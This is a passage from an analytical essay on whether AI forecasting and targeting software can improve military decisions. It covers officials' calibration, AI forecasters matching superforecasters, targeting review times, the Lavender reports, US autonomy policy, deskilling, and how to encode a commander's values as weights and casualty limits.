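*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of how well security officials judge probabilities. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. All attended one of four colleges for defence and security professionals, and in most classes more than 90 percent of students took part. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, which produced 63,130 estimates. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

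An official is well calibrated if the statements she calls 90 percent likely are true 90 percent of the time. The statements these officials called 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they called 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the official's estimates and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time. The officials had some knowledge, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores.

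The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the Nigerian group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions with two such versions, they added up to 110 percent. An analyst asked whether a building is a command post may therefore lean towards yes, and might also have leaned towards yes if asked whether it was a clinic.

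Errors of this size would matter a great deal in the earlier strike example. The bolder commander counts a mistaken strike as a loss of 9B, so striking at 90 percent certainty should break even. If only 57 percent of the sites judged 90 percent certain are military, each strike loses an average of 0.43 × 9B − 0.57B, or 3.3B. The whole loss comes from bad estimates, since the commander's values have not changed.

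A little training improves officials' estimates. Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before taking his survey. This group averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a useful gain for two minutes of reading, though 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50 percent every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Software could apply a similar correction permanently by moving every human estimate some way towards 50 percent. Friedman says that 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

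The surveys measured quick intuitions, but real intelligence work is slower. Friedman cites an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts they made as part of their jobs. The size of the error also depends on how hard the questions are, so the 57 percent figure would not hold for every set of questions. But officers often have to decide before careful analysis is possible, and first impressions influence the analysis that follows. Expertise doesn't reliably improve predictions. Thomas Scherer's review of the research for fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports that regional specialists predicted events in their own regions no better than other professionals did, and that people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders.

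### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments identified a small group of unusually accurate people, known as superforecasters, who are now the usual human standard for AI. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on questions drawn from prediction markets and public data, including records of armed conflict. The institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points in October 2025. It expected the models to match the superforecasters in about November 2026.

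They did so a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked first among the three, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and produces the final forecast. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

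The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a single round of old forecasts is not the same as competing against superforecasters who are forecasting now. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

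A live contest gives much the same result. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly has ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. The figures below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are the bots' average scores against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score |
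|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

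Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that ended on 5 September 2026. They took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and the scoring rewards whoever is close to the truth for longest, which suits a program that answers early and keeps updating. Still, the bots' progress has changed the mind of Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. He wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, but in August 2026 he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close.

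All these contests mix geopolitics with other subjects, such as oil prices and epidemics, so their scores don't isolate skill at forecasting wars. Most of their questions are also about what will happen, such as "Will the garrison withdraw this month?", whereas a commander needs to know what will happen if she acts. That requires answering conditional questions, such as "Will it withdraw if we bomb the bridge?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

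A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. If an army tends to bomb bridges when a garrison is already weak, withdrawals will often follow bombing even if the bombing doesn't cause them. The institute's researchers are testing whether AI can distinguish what an action causes from what only follows it. They use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one move and see what happens.

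Even with these gaps, the contests support giving machines a large part in prediction. The Hindustan Times article notes that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An army could afford thousands of these AI forecasts, and it could use human forecasters as well. Scherer's review for fp21 describes two studies in which experts adjusted a statistical forecast, and the average of the original and adjusted versions beat both. If that holds for language models, the best estimates may come from combining human judgment with machine forecasts for some time.

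### Speed and staff

An accurate estimate is useless if it comes too late. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI was greatly accelerating military decisions. Pointing to Ukraine, he warned, "If you do not adapt at speed and at scale, you die." Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), four serving US officers, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, quote him with approval in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*. They argue that AI could cut the time needed to plan an operation from days to hours by combining intelligence reports, drafting several courses of action and playing the enemy in war games.

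Silver and colleagues describe three ways of dividing a decision. With full delegation, the machine decides alone. With interaction, the person and the machine take turns, each working on what the other produced, as when officers use Maven to choose targets. With aggregation, they decide separately and their answers are then combined. Silver and colleagues would automate structured, repeatable decisions most and keep people closely involved in unpredictable ones. But the productivity gains they cite come from a study of business consultants, and they explicitly leave ethics, trust and enemy interference for others to examine.

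Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with the more than 2,000 needed in 2003.

This comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show whether the smaller group identified targets as accurately. The corps also developed its methods largely in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The count of 20 presumably leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the people who collect and label its data.

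Cutting staff a hundredfold also cuts human attention a hundredfold. If each cell had to handle 340 targets a day, the average rate of US strikes in the first weeks of the Iran war, and everyone worked 12 hours, the cell of 2,000 would have about 70 hours of staff time for each target and the cell of 20 would have 42 minutes. The army has lost nothing if the other 69 hours were spent copying coordinates between incompatible systems, but it has lost a safeguard if some of them were spent checking whether the building was still a barracks.

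How much speed is worth also depends on the commander's values. Suppose a site is 95 percent likely to hold a missile launcher, and a further check would establish whether it does but give the launcher time to leave. For the bolder commander, striking at once is worth 0.50B. Waiting is worth 0.95B times the chance that the launcher is still there after the check, so waiting is better if that chance is above 53 percent. A commander who gave the harm of a mistaken strike only the same weight as the benefit of a correct one would wait only if the chance were above 95 percent. The more cautious commander, who expects to lose 4B by striking at once, would always wait.

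Waiting is harder to justify if a launcher that escapes will do serious harm. If the bolder commander counts each escape as a loss of 5B, waiting is the better choice only when the launcher is more than 92 percent likely to stay put. This is why the case for automation is strongest in defence against incoming missiles, where delay does great harm and a mistaken shot usually does little. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find and fire at such missiles automatically. The argument is much weaker for a factory, because a factory does not move.

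### Strategies that people would miss

Some analysts hope that AI will find better plans as well as faster ones. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) starts with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses Grant marched his army deep into enemy territory without secure supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster, but the plan worked. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, think advanced AI will propose plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

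Hill and Blair's modern example is Move 37, which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Hill and Blair conclude from such cases that if a plan is valuable because no person would have thought of it, people will also struggle to see why it is good. The commander must then either carry out a strategy she doesn't understand or risk losing to an enemy who is willing to do so.

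Hill and Blair don't think explanations will solve this, because a machine can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They propose having several independently built systems work on the same problem. The plan goes to the commander if the systems agree, and people investigate if they don't. Artillery crews similarly fire only after separate calculations of the aim match.

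The proposal has two weaknesses. Agreement is reassuring only if the systems make different mistakes. Three systems that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in a thousand cases if their errors are unrelated, but as often as once in ten if they learned from the same flawed material. The check may also discard the plans it is meant to deliver. Other systems are likely to miss a truly original strategy, so their disagreement would send it to human reviewers, who by Hill and Blair's own argument can't tell whether it is brilliant or foolish.

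A deeper difference between Go and war is that the rules of Go define a win, and AlphaZero could play millions of games to learn which moves lead to one. Nobody can replay a war millions of times, and its participants often disagree about what would count as winning. Grant knew that he wanted to capture Vicksburg, but a machine given a badly chosen aim could pursue it just as creatively.

Direct evidence on AI as a military planner is scarce, and some of it weighs against giving machines more of the decision. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. The players used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

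In a game on 18 July about the Pacific, the team using the AI tool Donovan asked it for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team's reliance on the plan delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose.

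In the exercise on 1 July, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a policy much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, an omission the lead instructor noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't get from a new situation to an explanation that nothing in the material suggests, and that command depends on doing so.

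Two exercises are too little evidence for that conclusion. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and report no scores that compare teams with and without AI. The students also missed Taiwan, so the second exercise shows the value of an experienced instructor more than a general human advantage. GPT-4o was also an old model by late 2026. Language models have since solved important open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their design prevents new ideas. The first exercise is still a useful warning, though, because a stronger model could still produce a convincing plan that overlooks a shortage of fuel.

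### How far they would go

People who want machines to do more differ widely over what people should still do themselves. Juliette Kayyem, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, is among the more cautious. She told a conference in June 2026 that she wanted predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgment and responsibility before anyone acts (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). DeWees and colleagues, the three Air Force officers, hold a similar view.

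| Who | What machines would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kayyem | Predict | Decide, and answer for the decision |
| DeWees and colleagues | Estimate nearly all the probabilities | Set the values |
| Silver and colleagues | Draft and compare plans, and make some routine decisions alone | Approve plans and handle unpredictable cases |
| Hill and Blair | Devise strategies and check one another's work | Accept or reject plans they may not understand |

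Even Hill and Blair leave the final decision to a commander. But a commander who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan can't easily tell what it requires her to sacrifice. It might depend on losing a town that she would have refused to give up. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore protects human values only if she can see what would be lost under the plan.

### What better forecasts leave open

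The main reply to this view is that the evidence of people doing badly and machines doing well is about prediction, not values. Researchers can score Friedman's officials and the Metaculus bots by comparing each estimate with what turned out to be true. No later event can show whether a mistaken strike is 9 or 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, so even a perfect forecaster would have no better claim than anyone else to choose between those numbers.

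A defender of more automation can answer that people also apply their values badly. An officer may demand 99 percent certainty in the morning and settle for 90 when tired at night, although the stakes are the same. Software would apply the same threshold every time. This is a good argument for letting machines apply a standard, as long as the standard suits the cases, but somebody still has to choose it.

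Speed doesn't remove the need for that choice either. If a ship has ten seconds to respond to a missile, nobody on board has time to weigh the outcomes, so someone has to do it beforehand by deciding what the system may shoot at and at what level of certainty. People therefore make the judgment earlier, when they have more time to think but know less about the situation in which the machine will act.

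## The view that human judgment survives in name only

Setting values in advance keeps people in charge only if someone actually chooses them and someone later checks that they suit the case. Several lawyers and arms-control researchers doubt that this happens once software proposes targets faster than people can examine them. They argue that an officer still signs the order, but the software and whoever configured it have already determined most of what matters. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

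### What the US rule requires

The Pentagon first adopted Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Because this requirement is about design, a weapon can meet it by giving an operator the chance to think, even if the operator doesn't take it.

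"Appropriate" also has no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recalls that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That reason is sensible, but the vagueness leaves critics with no standard for calling a particular approval too hasty.

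The directive is also weaker than many people think. According to Lawfare, it only determines which weapons need an extra review before development, and neither bans nor permits any type. Shortly before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that Pentagon policy had never contained the phrase "human in the loop". Yet in 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator had always been in the loop, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

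The larger gap is that the directive covers weapons, while Maven is software that advises the people who use them. Tan finds it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would remove the doubt by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its 2023 policy and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*,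 but Congress still hadn't agreed on its annual defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave senators the official position in the spring of 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. Critics can accept both statements and still object that there may be little left to decide by the time a human makes the decision.

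### Which options reach the commander

A commander who is free to reject any plan she is shown still can't choose one she never sees. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that AI affects which information gets priority, which options look credible and how much time is left to consider them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software compares ten ways to attack a depot and shows the commander the three most likely to destroy it. The top plan has a 95 percent chance of success and would kill six civilians on average. The fifth plan has an 85 percent chance and would kill one. If the commander values destroying the depot at 100 points and subtracts 10 for each civilian death, the top plan is worth 95 − 60 = 35 points and the fifth is worth 85 − 10 = 75. She would prefer the fifth plan, but she never sees it because whoever designed the ranking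 left out civilian deaths.

Human staff have always filtered out options too, including good ones, but a commander can at least ask a staff officer what else he considered. The problem is partly a design problem, because software could make this easier by keeping every discarded plan and letting her sort them by civilian harm, though she would still have to suspect that something was missing before she looked for it.

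### The value choice inside a cut-off

A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a site becomes a "potential target". Suppose software scores 1,000 candidate sites from 1 to 100. The last column shows the result if the bolder commander from the earlier examples, for whom C = 9B, strikes every flagged site.

| Cut-off score | Sites flagged | Military | Civilian | Share military | Net result |
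|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | +100B |
| 70 | 400 | 340 | 60 | 85% | −200B |

Lowering the cut-off adds 200 sites, of which only 150 are military. That 75 percent rate is well below the commander's 90 percent threshold, but on a display that marks all 400 sites in the same yellow, the added sites look like the rest. A reviewer who checks whether each box looks plausible doesn't decide how sure the force ought to be, because an engineer has already decided that through a default setting, or a general through an order. Showing the estimated probability beside each box would let the commander apply her own threshold, provided the estimates were sound.

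Cut-offs for civilian harm raise the same problem in law. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) criticize legal debate for concentrating on autonomous weapons and largely overlooking decision support, which people tend to regard as a mere aid. They examine its place in the joint targeting cycle, in which a force selects targets, attacks them and assesses the results. Looking at the whole cycle makes sense because staff or software produce the estimates behind a legal judgment well before anyone approves the strike.

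Dorsey continues the argument in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), warning that heavy reliance on computational models may crowd out the contextual judgment that proportionality requires. She discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher rank. With a cut-off of five, for example, two strikes that would each kill four civilians would both be within the limit, even if one targeted an enemy general and the other a junior clerk. The law compares the deaths with the military advantage, so it might allow the first strike and forbid the second. A reviewer who sees only "within limits" for both has not made that comparison.

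Armies were already using numerical limits in place of legal tests before machine learning. AI makes it easier to apply those limits to a thousand cases a day.

### Time for each target

Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led US Central Command, said in April 2026 that its system could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. At 1,000 targets a day, a single reviewer who never slept would have about 86 seconds for each.

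With n people each working h hours a day, T targets and k people checking each target, the time each person has for one check, in seconds, is

t = 3,600nh / (kT).

For 1,000 targets a day and 12-hour shifts, this gives:

| People on the roster | One person checks each target | Two people check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
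| 2,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The pace of strikes alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people check them. Planners can also vet fixed sites, such as air-defence radars, months before a war. That leaves less to check on the first day, but it reintroduces the risk of out-of-date information.

Adding analysts doesn't help if one commander or legal adviser has to approve every strike. Even working around the clock, that person would still have only 86 seconds per target. She could spend ten minutes on each of the 100 hardest cases, which would leave 29 seconds for each of the other 900. But somebody has to identify the hard cases first, and if software does it, a site it has confidently misidentified will probably be among the 900.

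### Lavender

Critics most often cite Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham (2024) investigated it for the Israeli outlet +972, drawing on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) summarised their account. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate.

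Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one officer as saying that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Another told +972 that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams.

If 90 percent accurate means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, 3,700 of the 37,000 were there by mistake. If half of those were women, confirming each target's sex would have removed 1,850 people and raised the share of militants to about 95 percent. But a system designed to identify militants probably selected mostly men even when it was wrong, so the check would have caught fewer mistakes, and it could not have caught a male civil defence worker listed in error.

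The Israeli army disputes much of this. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, reports that the Israeli army acknowledged Lavender but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and called the published figures baseless. Fortune couldn't verify the officers' claims. The figures therefore rest on contested testimony, though it is detailed and comes from several people.

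A rival account accepts much of the testimony but blames commanders' policies more than hurried reviewers. It holds that the results are better explained by how confident commanders chose to be before marking someone and how many bystander deaths they chose to accept. Lindsay's suspicion that lax rules of engagement did more harm in Gaza than excessive trust in the software is consistent with this view. The +972 investigation partly supports it too. In its subtitle, +972 blames a permissive casualty policy as well as weak oversight, and its sources said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence.

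The arithmetic also supports the rival account. Fifty reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about four hours. If they spent half an hour on each and worked 12-hour days, they would need about a month. An army that wanted half an hour of scrutiny per person could have waited or assigned more staff, so the length of the list alone didn't force anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

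The two explanations can both be true, since a low cut-off lengthens the list and a long list encourages quick checks. But if commanders set the cut-off knowing roughly how many errors it would bring, they did exercise judgment, though they may have done so badly. The reviewers were then carrying out a decision that the commanders had made without seeing any of the individual cases. Saying that the machine decided would be misleading, and would shift blame away from whoever chose the cut-off.

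### Skills and staff

More time is useful only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Emelia Probasco, who reported on the 18th Airborne Corps' 20-person targeting cell in 2024, wrote about AI's effects on military decision-making and human judgment in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2026). She was particularly concerned with the Pentagon's efforts to bring more capable systems into operations and training.

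Training matters because of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. An analyst learns to tell a barracks from a school by studying hundreds of images, most of them easy. Once software sorts the easy ones, new analysts get less practice and see mainly unusual cases. Eventually the people who check the software will have learned the work from its output, so they are likely to miss what it misses.

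Suppose software flags 1,000 sites and 27 of them are civilian, the same error rate as in the earlier classifier example. Reviewers who catch two-thirds of the errors miss 9. If their skills fade and they catch only one-third, they miss 18. The number of mistaken strikes doubles, although the software is as accurate as before and a person still approves every strike.

The ability to weigh evidence fades first. An officer who can no longer read imagery may still know exactly how bad it would be to bomb a school, but she can't act on that knowledge if she doesn't notice the school. Her sense of the harm strikes do might also weaken if she mostly sees coloured boxes, though this is more speculative.

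The deskilling argument is still largely a forecast. The number of Maven users doubled during 2026, so most of them have had little time to lose skills, and others may never have had those skills. Friedman's survey shows that unaided officials weren't good at estimating to begin with. Armies can also make analysts practise without the software. They need to start early, however, because lost experience takes years to rebuild, whereas a commander can order slower checks in the middle of a war.

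Staff cuts could make this worse. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people moved detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems before Maven. An army can safely cut that work. But Kurilla pointed out that more data also created a need for more people to review and approve targets. An army that considers only the labour saved will cut too many staff. If a tenth of the reviewers handle ten times the targets, each target gets a hundredth of the review time.

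AI oversight in the Pentagon is already thinly staffed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The office also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after its release. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey didn't examine how people review targets. Still, the findings suggest that an officer who doubts a tool may have few specialists to ask.

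### What commanders can still change

The Pentagon answers that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. A commander who thinks 86 seconds is too short can therefore demand more time, and if she doesn't, she has chosen to rush.

The Cove shows what a slower procedure might look like. It imagines an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and a legal adviser with 30 seconds to comment. Before comparing that figure with any threshold, the officer would need to know where it came from. The Cove suggests several rules that a unit could adopt:

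- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- A second officer approves any strike above a set level of risk to civilians.
- The legal adviser works through a script, which begins by asking whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
- Staff flag recommendations that come from doubtful data or a recently updated model, and the unit reviews AI-recommended strikes afterwards.

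These rules slow the work. If two people must each spend 15 minutes on every target, a team of 20 working 12-hour shifts can check 480 targets a day instead of 1,000. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much harm the unchecked targets would do if left alone, which is itself a question of values. A commander who decides this openly is exercising judgment in the full sense, even if she chooses speed.

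But the commander may not feel free to choose otherwise. Marijan worries about forces that measure success by the speed and scale of their targeting, and a commander in such a force has a reason to avoid any procedure that halves her numbers. The reply works best where her superiors would accept the lower count.

Legal responsibility can also fall on someone who had little practical control, or on nobody. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and they search the area for individual tanks. If they then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any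 AI system involved. If every unit relies on the same software, relying on it may come to look reasonable, and nobody will be held responsible for its mistakes.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers have stopped thinking. If 97 percent of flagged sites are military, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them, and so would a careless one who rejected 3 percent at random. An army could tell the two apart by mixing known civilian sites into a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. It could then repeat the exercise with 20 seconds and with 14 minutes for each site to test whether more time helps. Experiments on automation bias suggest that extra time alone may not be enough to make reviewers careful.

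## Whether a commander's values can be written down or learned

If hurried reviewers can't apply a commander's values to every target, an army could try building those values into the software. Commanders could write them down as rules and numbers, or a program could infer them from the choices commanders make. Both methods can work for narrow decisions that recur often, but they are much less reliable in situations nobody has met before. With either method, the army still has to decide whose values the software should have.

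### Orders as a partial utility function

Armies already write down part of what they value. Objectives define what counts as a gain, while rules of engagement and casualty limits restrict how a unit may pursue it. Together they work like a utility function with gaps. They rank a destroyed radar above an intact one, but they seldom settle how many aircraft are worth losing to destroy the radar. Officers fill such gaps as they go. Software needs a value for each gap and uses a default setting if no commander supplies one.

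A program can take account of civilian deaths in two ways. A weight subtracts points for each expected death, so a large enough military gain can outweigh any number of deaths. A hard limit rules out every plan above a fixed number of deaths, whatever the gain. Let V be a plan's military value and D its expected civilian deaths. With a weight w, the program picks the plan with the largest V − wD. With a limit L, it picks the largest V among plans where D is no more than L. Here are three invented plans:

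| Plan | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score at 2 points per death | Score at 10 points per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | 88 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 72 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 68 | 60 |

A limit of five deaths, with no weight on each death, selects plan B. No weight used without a limit would select B, because plan A is best below 6 points per death and plan C is best above 6. The results differ because the limit gives no weight to the first five deaths and treats any beyond them as infinitely bad. The limit also applies to each strike separately, so an army could stay within it while carrying out 300 strikes with four expected deaths each, killing about 1,200 civilians.

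Weights have the opposite fault, since a valuable enough target can justify any harm. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however much an attacker would gain, and no finite weight can guarantee compliance. A force therefore needs limits to rule out what it will never do and weights to choose among the remaining options. In the example, a limit of five deaths combined with a weight of 10 selects plan C.

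Even a hard limit involves a trade-off when the facts are uncertain. Almost any building has some tiny chance of being a hospital, so software that took "never bomb a hospital" literally would rule out almost every building. Somebody has to decide what chance is small enough to ignore. If the threshold is one in 1,000, a campaign of 1,000 strikes, each with that risk, has about a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one hospital.

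DeWees and colleagues think commanders can supply the missing numbers if developers present them with realistic hypothetical choices. Commanders would also have to record trade-offs that officers now leave unspoken, such as accepting a 12 percent chance that a crew will not survive because the target is worth it. DeWees and colleagues expect the result to reflect a leader's values better than even the most careful rules of engagement could. They note that their method is complicated by the fact that people's attitudes to risk change with how a choice is framed. A commander might accept a plan that saves 90 of 100 soldiers and reject the same plan when her staff describe it as losing 10.

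Software seems able to apply stated values. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents act on their own predictions or pass the decision to a person. Without guidance, the models differed widely in how readily they handed decisions over, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted what it would do. When the researchers told the models how serious each kind of error was and let them reason at length, the models' choices came close to the best possible. But the experiment assumed that the seriousness of each kind of error was known and fixed, which is rarely true in war.

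### The body count

Even a commander who can state her aim may have no way to measure it. In Vietnam, the United States wanted to wear down its enemy's ability and will to fight. Captured ground meant little, so the number of enemy dead became a popular measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, connects this choice to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, who brought management methods from Ford to the Pentagon.

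According to Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, the body count failed because units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors and because it did not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. More honest reporting would have fixed only the exaggeration. The overall total may still not have been too high, since many communist soldiers died where nobody could count their bodies.

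Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later sent 60 questions about the war to 173 Army generals who had commanded in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. Only 2 percent considered the body count an effective measure of success, Gallitelli reports. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that almost 70 percent of the generals had been uncertain of the war's objectives. This uncertainty is a more basic obstacle than a poor measure, because nobody can write down an aim that the people running the war can't identify.

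A better choice of statistic might have helped a little. *The War in Numbers* explains that in the early 1960s officials also compared how many weapons each side captured, which they could count more accurately than deaths. It adds that McNamara and General Paul Harkins, the first head of the US command in Vietnam, pressed for figures that showed progress. An article in War on the Rocks argues that critics make too much of the body count. Harkins's successor, William Westmoreland, doubted the count's accuracy, and his headquarters took in more than 180 measures, none of which adequately described the war. Adding measures to a formula therefore doesn't guarantee that it will measure success well.

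Software would make a bad measure more dangerous because it would apply the measure so consistently. Suppose a program ranks operations by expected enemy deaths. Sweeping a village would kill 30 fighters but anger enough people to produce 50 recruits. An ambush on a jungle trail would kill 10 and produce none. The program would pick the sweep, leaving the enemy 20 fighters stronger, even though the ambush would leave it 10 weaker. If it learned from reports that exaggerated the results of sweeps, it would rank sweeps even higher. A general who thought the count was foolish could quietly give it little weight when choosing where to fight, but a program that maximises the count could not.

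### A war that nobody could rehearse

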